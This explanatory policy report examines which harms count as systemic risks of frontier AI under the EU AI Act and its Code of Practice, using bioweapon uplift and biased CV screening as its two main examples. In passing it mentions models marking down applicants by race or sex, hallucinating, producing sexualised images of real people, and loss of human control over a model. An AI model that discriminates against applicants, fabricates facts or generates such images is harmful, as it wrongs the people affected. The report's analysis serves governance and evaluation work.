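# Which Harms Count as Systemic Risks of Frontier AI

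## Frontier models, evaluations and lists of risks

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangers before release. No company can test for every conceivable harm, so laws, official codes and the companies' own policies list the harms to look for. Nearly all of these lists include help with building weapons, help with cyberattacks and loss of human control over the model. Only some include disinformation, election interference and discrimination. This report covers which harms a developer must look for before it releases a frontier model, and who decides.

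Models are tested for the harms on the list, and bad results can delay a release. Other harms may not be tested for at all, or nobody may have to act on the results.

### General-purpose and frontier models

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many different products. The EU's AI Act, reproduced in a public guide run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, defines such a model by its "significant generality" and its competence across a wide range of tasks. *General-purpose AI models*, from Germany's network regulator (the Bundesnetzagentur), contrasts this with a specialised model that might only spot faulty components on a production line. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, can explain photosynthesis to a schoolchild, write software and rank job applications.

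Regulators also distinguish the model from the system, which is the finished product that someone builds around a model. Hiring software, for example, is a system. The language model inside it usually comes from a different company, which may not know that anyone is using the model to hire.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at a given time. Where the frontier begins depends on the definition. California's law defines it by computing power and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, defines it by capability and sets no numerical threshold.

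A numerical threshold is easy to check but goes out of date. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. The experts who drafted its Safety and Security chapter had 5 to 15 companies in mind. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models.

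### Kinds of evaluation

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how it affects people. Question sets are the cheapest kind. The Virology Capabilities Test, one of seven biology tests in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), scores a model's answers to questions with several correct options. In expert red-teaming, specialists look for weaknesses and ways to misuse the model. For example, a virologist might spend a week trying to persuade a chatbot to give instructions that it should refuse to give.

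Tests of safeguards check whether a model's protections hold up under attack. For instance, testers might retrain a model on a small set of examples and count how many dangerous requests it then answers. Uplift studies are experiments that compare people who have a model with people who don't. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave AI models to 77 laboratory novices and left another 76 with only the internet.

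The difference between testing a model's capabilities and testing its propensities matters a great deal. A capability is what a model can do when someone pushes it. To find the upper limit, testers give the model tools, extra computing time and further training, as a determined attacker would. A propensity is what a model tends to do in ordinary use, so testers measuring one don't need to find that limit. For example, almost any language model could write a racist rejection letter on request, but a job applicant has more reason to care how the model ranks applications when nobody has mentioned race. An appendix to the Code, in the Future of Life Institute copy, lists offensive cyber skills and weapons knowledge among the capabilities and "discriminatory bias" among the propensities.

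### From a risk category to a release decision

A risk category leads to a scenario, the scenario to a test, the test to a threshold, and the threshold to a decision about release, which may be to delay it. The European Commission's Code sets out all of these steps.

A developer that signs the Safety and Security chapter begins with a list of risks that always includes weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The developer adds any others that it judges to be systemic for its model. For each risk, it then writes scenarios that describe how the harm could come about. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report that applies a framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, builds its scenarios from the setting in which a model operates, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible.

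The developer then runs evaluations and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. Under the Code, the estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate". The developer compares the findings with risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin, because the tests may not have revealed everything the model can do. If the risk is acceptable, the developer can release the model. Otherwise, it must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards, and repeat the whole process.

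CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. This is a large gap in the arrangement, because nothing stops a company from choosing a lenient limit. The company does have to set the limit in advance, which stops it from changing the limit the week before a launch.

### An undisputed risk: help with a biological weapon

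Hardly anyone objects to testing whether a model can help someone build a virus. In a typical scenario, a person with no laboratory training wants to build one from a known genetic sequence and asks the model for help at every step.

The tests usually start with question sets, on which frontier models already outperform experts. Keeping cells alive takes more than answering questions about cell culture, so Hong and colleagues tested people in a laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the construction of a virus, without protocols or training on the equipment. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) finished the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

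This result is striking, but it doesn't rule out a risk. With only nine finishers, the trial could detect only a very large effect. When the team pooled the data from all the tasks afterwards, its best estimate was that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the team monitored. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

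A developer can nevertheless set a threshold for this risk, such as "the model gives novices substantial help with the scenario", and decide in advance to block certain answers, limit access to vetted users or delay release if the model reaches it. What counts as substantial is a judgement call, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how far developers can rely on capability tests for such decisions as unresolved. Some of the links are therefore weak, but they all exist, and a bad enough result can stop a release.

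### A disputed risk: biased job screening

Suppose an employer asks a model to pick the best hundred of ten thousand applications, and the model marks down applicants whose names sound Black or female. Nobody has to intend this harm, and the scenario is close to everyday practice. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a Society for Human Resource Management figure that about one in four organisations use automation or AI in hiring.

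There is also a test for hiring bias, and in some respects it is better than the biology trial. Researchers submit identical résumés under different names and compare the outcomes, a method first used on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) covers 14 models, with 24,024 paired postings per model for race alone, compared with 153 participants in the biology trial. The direction of the bias reversed across model generations, and only one model favoured white-sounding names.

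The hard step is setting a threshold, which requires deciding how large a gap between men and women is too large and which instructions to test with. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, contrasts a finding that ChatGPT reproduced the gendered framing of job advertisements with several findings that models preferred women. It suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the user frames the task and how the advertisement is worded. If that's right, a model could pass with one employer's prompt and fail with another's, and the developer doesn't write either prompt.

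This is partly why existing duties tend to apply to the hiring tool. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The EU classifies hiring software as high-risk, but its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply only from 2 December 2027, as Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

The Code includes non-discrimination among the examples that a developer must draw on when it compiles its list of risks, but the developer may conclude that the risk is not systemic for its model. If the developer keeps the risk, it must base its tiers on capabilities. Bias is a propensity, and propensities may only supplement a tier. For risks outside the four compulsory ones, however, the European Commission's text allows the developer to use "other appropriate" criteria where tiers are unsuitable. A company could run the résumé test, publish a poor result and release the model on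 schedule without breaking any rule in the Code that sets a numerical threshold.

Part of the obstacle is non-technical. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said of bias that "there are no evals for them", although outside researchers have published many bias tests. Another called bias "not a priority right now", citing the political climate. The team also scored how much detail 186 developer reports and 248 later sources gave on bias, privacy and other social impacts. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. Some of that gap comes from selection, since the sample included outside studies because they tested for one of these harms, but included developer reports whether or not they did. Still, the tests are evidently feasible, since outside evaluators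 continue to run them.

### Who draws up the lists

Legislators set the outer bounds of which risks count. The EU's AI Act covers risks to everything from public health to fundamental rights, while California's law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines by deaths, injuries and financial damage.

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models and can tell developers about risks they must then take into account. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

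Government AI institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce, exert influence through their research and testing. Signatories of the Code must consider what the international network of such institutes publishes, if the AI Office has endorsed it for that purpose.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the policies of several developers, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each company chooses which risks its policy covers, and legal enforcement has not ended that discretion. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it is enforcing, because developers still partly decide what "frontier" and "safe" mean and when to stop testing. She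 proposes a public taxonomy that would make those choices visible without dictating them. The Code supports her point, since developers make the first judgement about which risks to list beyond the four compulsory ones.

### Three ways to select risks

In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 academic works and identified 13 categories of risk, including democracy, discrimination, environmental damage and harm to animals. They recorded what the literature discusses and did not judge whether any of it was plausible. A list short enough to test models against requires a principle for selecting risks, and three are in use.

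**Severity.** Developers look for the worst outcomes, and OpenAI's framework emphasizes them. Under its criteria, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a harm must be severe and either immediate or irreversible. It must also be plausible, measurable and new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021. A biological attack easily qualifies. Biased screening fits less well because its harm builds up gradually and hiring software could discriminate well before 2021.

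The best argument for going by severity is that some mistakes can't be corrected afterward. The World Internet Conference report takes a similar view. It ranks misuse, damage to the information environment and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns today, yet it recommends quick response and containment for harms that occur often and spread fast. It reserves dangerous-capability tests before release for harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse. This approach works for frequent harms only if someone notices them and responds quickly, but a rejected applicant rarely learns that a model was involved.

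**Dependence on advanced capability.** Under this criterion, a risk belongs on the list if it grows with a model's abilities or first appears at the frontier. Withholding the newest model doesn't prevent harm that an older model anyone can download would also do. Help with making a virus meets the criterion, at least in principle, because a weak model gives bad advice. Biased résumé screening seems to be a poor fit, because older models can also rank résumés and the bias has changed direction from one generation to the next. However, employers hand more of the decision to a model as it improves, so even a constant bias could do more harm.

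**Reach.** Under this principle, whether a harm is systemic depends on how many people and businesses use the model. The European Commission accepts in its questions and answers on the Act that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through reach. This principle reverses the results for the two examples. The size of the customer base matters much less for a biological attack, which needs only one user, than for hiring, where it is nearly all that matters. If a model screens a million applicants, half from each of two groups, and passes one group at a rate one percentage point lower, 5,000 fewer people in that group get an interview, and no single employer would notice anything odd. The principle's weakness is that it counts almost any flaw in a popular product as a systemic risk.

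Few actual lists follow a single principle. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to both advanced capabilities and reach, and whether it covers biased screening depends on how those two conditions combine.

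## What "systemic risk" means in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65), has four conditions. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the Union market (the EU's single market). That impact must come either from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety or security, to fundamental rights, or to society at large. Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model's developer to the companies that build products on it and to their customers.

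The word "or" in the definition joins reach and negative effects, which are two ways of having an impact on the market. Neither is an alternative to the condition about capabilities, so on a plain reading a risk doesn't become systemic just because a model has many users. If a popular model marks down women's CVs when screening job applicants, the harm has reach and affects a fundamental right, since the EU Charter protects people from discrimination. To count as systemic, the risk would still have to be shown to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and much of the legal argument is about the word "specific".

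Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the bar rises as models improve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the bar isn't fixed. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

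### A term from finance

Economists and bank regulators used the term "systemic risk" long before anyone applied it to AI. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes a standard definition from Kaufman and Scott, who describe it as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". For example, when one bank fails, the banks that lent to it may also fail, and then a bakery that never dealt with any of them may be unable to get a loan.

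Nothing in Article 3(65) requires a system to break down. Uuk and colleagues point out this difference and take the Act's term to mean large-scale risks to society. The nearest thing to contagion in the Act's definition is the condition about the value chain. If a leading language model is biased, the hiring, lending and moderation tools that other companies build on it can all inherit the bias. (The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, uses the same term for a different set of harms.)

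### Which models the rules cover

A developer has to look for systemic risks only if its model counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

*Article 51* presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has high-impact capabilities. That is a hundred times the level at which the European Commission generally starts treating a model as general-purpose. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) multiplied by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore use about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

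The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, so notice may be due before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties apply in the meantime.

The European Commission won't accept the argument that a model poses no systemic risk because of its safeguards. Hacker and colleagues disagree. They argue that high-impact capabilities can't be enough on their own for classification, because a very advanced model with near-perfect guardrails might pose no systemic risk. The Commission seems to have the better case, since Article 51 makes high-impact capabilities sufficient, although developers can contest the classification in exceptional cases. Also, if a model left the class because of its safeguards, its developer would no longer have a duty to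 check that they work.

The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The criteria listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the training data and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission's *Recital 111* also mentions the number of business and end users, so a model can be designated partly because it is widely used. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model. R1 is below the threshold according to DeepSeek's statements, but the Commission could still designate it based on criteria such as user numbers.

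### What the developer must assess

Article 55, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). The developer must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", whether they come from developing, selling or using the model, report serious incidents, and protect the model from cyberattacks. The European Commission expects developers to keep assessing risks throughout the model's life, which begins with the main training run.

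Recital 110 of the AI Act gives examples of systemic risks, including negative effects on democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". It also lists concerns that "international approaches" have identified, among them weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Judges use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own.

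Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, one of whom helped write the Act as a parliamentary staffer, report that the drafters took the recital almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code, an international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. This shows that the drafters wanted to include rights and democracy. It's also a reason not to read too much into each phrase. The people who wrote the Hiroshima Code weren't working with the Act's definition, so they had no need to ask which risks were "specific" to anything.

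The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change these rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes other definitions in Article 3. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it changes only the procedure for assessing codes of practice. A new provision on bias allows developers of any AI model to process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct discrimination, but makes clear that they are not obliged to look for it.

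The 10^25 threshold also remained unchanged, although the Commission can change it without a new law. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments.

### Three readings of "specific"

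Hacker and colleagues distinguish three things that "specific to the high-impact capabilities" could mean.

On the narrowest reading, the word refers to kinds of risk, so help with cyberattacks would count as a systemic risk only if less advanced models gave no such help at all.

Alternatively, it could refer to the level of risk, which Article 3(2) defines as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A risk would then count if that combination is markedly greater in the most advanced models. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with an old model's help and a 5% chance with a new one's. The increase of four percentage points would count under this reading, even though older models could already help with attacks.

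The broadest reading covers risks from any capability that the most advanced models have, including those that older models also have, such as writing text or generating images.

The choice between these readings has large consequences, as four examples show.

| Harm | Only kinds of risk unique to advanced models | Risks markedly higher in advanced models | Risks from any capability of advanced models |
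|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a bioweapon | No, older models give some help | Yes, if newer models help attackers much more | Yes |
| Personalised political persuasion | No, older models can write tailored messages | Depends on whether newer models change more minds | Yes |
| Biased CV screening | No, older models also rank CVs unfairly | Disputed | Yes |
| Sexualised images of real people | No, small image models make them | Probably not | Yes, if the model generates images |

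Only the reading based on levels separates the systemic risks from the others in these examples, and applying it requires measurement. Counting only unique kinds of risk would exclude almost all of them, even the weapons risks that everyone agrees are systemic, while counting risks from any capability would leave almost nothing out.

Those facts are incomplete even for bioweapons. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues compared novices with AI to novices with only the internet. A test of whether the risk is specific in this sense would compare people using the newest models with people using older ones.

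Sexualised images are the clearest case of a serious harm that probably fails the Act's test for systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues cite "nudification", the use of image models to undress people in photographs, as a severe harm that non-frontier models already cause. They also cite Grok, the chatbot that produced such images in large numbers on the social network X, and attribute the scale of that harm to the combination of model and platform.

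In July 2026 the European Union adopted a separate ban on selling AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026 and applies regardless of how advanced the underlying model is. It also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result.

### Is biased screening worse in advanced models?

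Hacker and colleagues review the research on whether bias increases with a model's size and find mixed results. Training on human feedback reduces some explicit bias in larger models, but implicit bias, which shows up in a model's associations rather than its explicit statements, seems to grow with size in the Llama and GPT families. Hacker and colleagues still conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk under the Act, mainly because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more.

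This argument is vulnerable because a model can do more harm than an older one without being more biased, if it screens more people. In the example of a million applicants, 5,000 people missed out on an interview because of a gap of one percentage point. With an older model that had the same gap but screened only 100,000 applicants, 500 would have missed out, a tenth as many.

Whether that increase is specific to the new model's capabilities depends on why employers switched. If they switched because the new model reads CVs better, its capabilities explain the extra harm. If the model came bundled with their office software, the extra harm comes from reach alone, which isn't enough under the definition. The argument from wider use can succeed only with evidence about why employers adopt these models, and the paper provides none.

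They are also stricter about hallucinations, false statements that models present as fact. They cite a 2024 study by Chelli and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Because newer models tend to make fewer errors, they see at best "a narrow road" to treating hallucinations as systemic. Yet people use advanced models just as widely for facts as for hiring. If wider use can make discrimination count as a systemic risk despite mixed evidence on bias, it should also strengthen the case for counting hallucinations, unless falling error rates outweigh the growth in use.

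Environmental damage meets this test more easily. Hacker and colleagues argue that the most advanced models, especially those that reason at length before answering, use disproportionate amounts of energy. So the test can admit a diffuse harm to society, not just weapons and cyberattacks, provided that the harm clearly grows as models advance.

### Why the level of risk probably decides

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a wider rule, but they conclude that the reading based on levels prevails in law. Some of their reasons for this conclusion are stronger than others.

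Article 51 almost rules out the broadest reading, because it ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power. If writing fluent text were a high-impact capability, every chatbot would have one, and a threshold of 10^25 operations would be an odd way to identify the relevant models.

The definition of risk in Article 3(2) is also good evidence, since probability and severity come in degrees. So is the statement in the European Commission's text of Recital 110 that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". When Hacker and colleagues cite this passage, they mention capabilities and leave out reach. The omission matters because the full phrase supports the idea that wider use can make a risk more systemic. But the phrase can't replace the condition about capabilities, because a recital can't override an article.

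They also rely on the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines, both of which treat high-impact capabilities as something beyond ordinary text generation. These documents are weaker evidence of what the Act means, because the Code is voluntary, the guidelines aren't binding, and officials and experts wrote both after the legislators had finished. They are good evidence of how the Commission will enforce the Act, which may be what a developer most wants to know.

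The main difficulty with interpreting "specific" by level of risk is that it stretches the word's ordinary meaning. Fever isn't specific to flu just because flu causes higher fevers than a cold. This reading is still preferable, mostly because one alternative leaves hardly any systemic risks and the other makes the threshold pointless.

Hacker and colleagues think the Act's drafters made a mistake by combining the definition of systemic risk with the question of which developers must deal with it. They would define systemic risk by its effects and state separately which models the duties cover. Legislators could then reasonably spare small companies the expense of risk assessments without implying that small models are harmless.

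They add that, under the current wording, an older model can drop out of the class when better ones appear, even if people use it exactly as before. This problem is smaller than it sounds. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations stays above that threshold however old it gets, and when a developer contests the classification, the European Commission considers whether the model was among the most advanced at the time of notification.

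### The negotiators' objection

People who negotiated the Act have argued that risks to human rights needn't come from high-impact capabilities and can result simply from wide adoption. This was the central claim of a letter they sent in March 2025 to Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, after a draft of the Code had made the assessment of many rights risks optional. The signatories included Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues endorsed the claim.

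The negotiators argue that a code of practice can't make it voluntary to assess risks to rights and democracy. On their reading, the rules cover a model because of its capability or its impact through reach, and the developer of every covered model must assess its systemic risks, which include negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole.

The negotiators are right that Article 51 determines which models are covered and that Article 55 then requires an assessment. Their argument about what systemic risks include is weaker. They cite the list of protected interests in Article 3(65) but pass over the start of the definition, which requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The test of high-impact capabilities therefore applies to the risk as well as the model. Because Article 55 uses the defined term, the same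 requirement applies there.

But the Commission could designate a mediocre model with 50 million European users because its impact is equivalent to that of a more advanced model. If only risks specific to high-impact capabilities counted as systemic, the developer would have to assess systemic risks even though its model had none. Legislators are unlikely to have intended that.

The European Commission has not settled whether a model without high-impact capabilities can pose systemic risk. In its guidelines, it reasons that such a model does not, but in its questions and answers, it also counts risks from "other models that have an equivalent impact".

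Recital 110 also supports the negotiators. It names discrimination and democratic processes, so an interpretation that excluded them altogether would be hard to defend. But it lists risks that models "could" pose, so one can still ask whether a particular model poses them to the required degree. The Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights also supports the negotiators, but not conclusively, because other parts of the Act, such as the rules on hiring software, serve that aim too.

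The negotiators know what they intended, but EU judges interpret a law mainly by its wording, context and purpose, and a letter sent after the law's adoption is poor evidence of any of these.

A developer probably can't ignore risks to fundamental rights as a class, but it doesn't have to treat all of them as systemic. Article 55 covers "possible" systemic risks, and a developer can hardly know whether its new model discriminates more than older ones unless someone measures both. The Act therefore seems to require some testing for bias, even if only markedly higher risks count as systemic. It doesn't seem to require the developer to fix a bias that is no worse than before, unless wider use that stems from the model's capabilities has made the harm much greater.

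### What counts as an impact on the market

The condition about the Union market raises a similar problem. Hacker and colleagues describe a narrow reading that counts only economic or commercial effects, and a wide reading that treats the legal order governing the market, including fundamental rights, as part of the market.

| Harm | Only economic effects count | Effects on rights count too |
|---|---|---|
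| Help with a bioweapon | Yes, an outbreak would disrupt work and trade | Yes |
| Personalised political persuasion | Hard to show | Yes, at sufficient scale |
| Biased CV screening | Yes, if many employers use the model | Yes |
| Sexualised images of real people | Doubtful, the main harm is to dignity and privacy | Yes, at sufficient scale |

Biased screening meets this requirement more easily than the requirement that a risk be "specific". Hacker and colleagues point out that biased hiring keeps workers out of jobs that suit them, and that biased credit scoring cuts people off from capital. Both harms are plainly economic. The narrow, economic reading is more likely to exclude political persuasion, because a manipulated election could do enormous damage without any clear effect on trade.

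Supporters of the narrow reading can appeal to the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the sake of the single market. But the Digital Services Act has the same basis and no such condition, so the treaty didn't force legislators to include the condition in the AI Act. This weakens the argument from legal basis, though it also gives the narrow reading some support, because it suggests that legislators wanted the condition to have an effect.

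Hacker and colleagues prefer the wide reading, but if any harm to fundamental rights is automatically an impact on the market, the condition adds nothing to the list of protected interests that follows it. They concede that the wording isn't conclusive and rely on the Act's aims, which include protecting fundamental rights, and on its scope, which goes well beyond commerce. They also have a partial answer in the word "significant", which would still exclude small or isolated violations. For the longer term, they recommend deleting the condition.

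The dispute may hardly matter for the most popular models. Under the definition, market impact can come from reach alone, so if businesses across Europe depend on a model, its developer would struggle to argue that the condition isn't met, whatever the harm.

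## How the EU Code of Practice chose its list of risks

The AI Act defines systemic risk but leaves it to a code of practice to identify the "type and nature" of such risks. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups. These experts wrote the code. Around 1,000 stakeholders took part, including AI companies, academics, civil society groups and national governments.

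Between November 2024 and July 2025, the number of risks that every signatory must assess fell from six to four. The drafters merged automated AI research into loss of control and removed discrimination from the compulsory list.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
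| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of oversight | No separate entry | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Compulsory, including disinformation | Compulsory, narrower | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory, narrower | Optional | Example to draw on |
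| Privacy | Optional | Signatories must consider it | Optional | Example to draw on |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Signatories must consider them | Optional | Example to draw on |

### A list before the criteria

The first draft's entry on manipulation was much broader than those in later drafts. In the European Commission's copy, it covered large-scale disinformation and misinformation, which is unintentionally false. Its examples included loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". The entry on discrimination was a single line about large-scale illegal discrimination.

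Signatories could add other risks, such as major accidents or mass surveillance, but they didn't have to. The drafters published the list before they had settled on criteria for choosing risks. They asked readers what makes a risk systemic, which risks to add next, and what to do about AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, complained that the list favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms to rights for which there was already evidence (CDT, 2024). Discrimination was still on the compulsory list at that point, so the complaint was about its balance. CDT did, however, approve of judging risks by likelihood as well as severity. That approach favours frequent harms such as biased hiring, which a list of worst cases tends to miss.

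### The criteria in the second draft

Five weeks later, the drafters narrowed the entries on manipulation and discrimination. Manipulation now had to be large-scale, harmful and specific to high-impact capabilities such as persuasion. The drafters removed the words "disinformation" and "misinformation" but kept election interference as an example. Discrimination had to come from the model's own propensities, which excluded deliberate misuse, but the entry still covered bias that a model passes on to products other companies build with it.

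The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) gives the considerations behind its list of risks. Some come from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Others concern the nature of the harm: whether it happens quickly, sets off further harms, is hard to reverse, or can be caused on a large scale by a few people or events. The remaining, practical considerations are whether major international frameworks recognise the risk, whether a model developer can assess it, and whether anyone has shown that at least parts of it can be tested.

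Discrimination does poorly on most of the considerations about the nature of the harm, partly because it builds up gradually, but it does very well on the practical ones. The Hiroshima Code, one of the frameworks the drafters consulted, includes it, and researchers have long tested models for bias. These practical considerations were probably a major reason it made the list.

Signatories also promised to consider a second group of risks beyond the five compulsory ones, including privacy, child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. If a signatory decided that any of these was systemic for its model, it had to define a level of risk that it would not accept, based on expected harm, scale of use or the model's capabilities. This suited harms to rights better than the final Code does, because the final Code ties risk tiers to capabilities.

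Some critics thought the second draft left companies too much freedom even on the compulsory risks. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* objected that developers had a "significant margin" to decide whether a case was serious enough to count as election manipulation.

In a note within the draft, the AI Office warned that the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines, because systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every developer, including those that don't sign the Code. The list stayed in the final Code.

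### Why discrimination became optional

In the third draft, dated 11 March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination to a list of optional risks. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues reproduced this long list, which also included public health, critical infrastructure, freedom of expression, privacy, child abuse material, the environment, financial stability and democratic processes.

According to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), developers still had to consider the "optional" risks where they were reasonably foreseeable, but had to select them for further assessment only if they were specific to high-impact capabilities. The drafters also made risk tiers mandatory only for the four compulsory risks. A company could therefore decide that its model posed a systemic risk of discrimination without setting a tier at which that risk became unacceptable.

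The drafters explained, in a passage CDT quotes, that they considered the optional risks serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", naming the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. As a second reason, CDT inferred from the text that the drafters had read the Act's definition narrowly and left out risks that don't result directly from a model's most advanced capabilities.

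The opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the drafters' work as mainly streamlining, clarifying, adding details and simplifying. It doesn't mention that they had shortened the compulsory list of risks.

It is hard to tell how much companies influenced this change. The drafters reported 354 responses to their survey on the first draft and 336 on the second, but they rarely said who had made a request. Developers also had their own workshops. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) called the first draft "an important step", but the company runs a platform for sharing models, and its view may differ from that of the largest developers.

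Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, two of whom took part in the drafting process, concluded that it was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". Their main evidence is that someone at a workshop for civil society in March 2025 spoke of reducing the requirements on companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation. The workshop's rules kept them from naming the speaker, so readers can't tell whether it was one of the drafters. The remark is consistent with their explanation but is weak evidence for it.

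### Whether other laws fill the gap

CDT went through the laws that the drafters had named and argued that none of them does the job. (Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT's European office, so her article and CDT's analysis are not independent of each other.)

Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished systems, and many products built on a general-purpose model aren't in a high-risk category. The maker of a high-risk product, such as hiring software, must manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own system or by providing technical information. If hiring software is biased because of the underlying model, redesigning the software may not remove the bias. The Act also requires some organisations to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, but most private companies are exempt.

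CDT found similar gaps elsewhere. Data protection authorities were still working out, case by case, how the GDPR applies to AI models. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines. The Digital Markets Act covers only companies the EU has designated as gatekeepers, and it doesn't require them to assess risks to rights.

The argument about the underlying model is the strongest of these. A company that sells hiring software can test it for bias and switch to another model, but it usually can't retrain the model it rents. The third draft required the model's developer to document its measures for detecting bias in its data, but not to show that documentation to the companies that build on its model.

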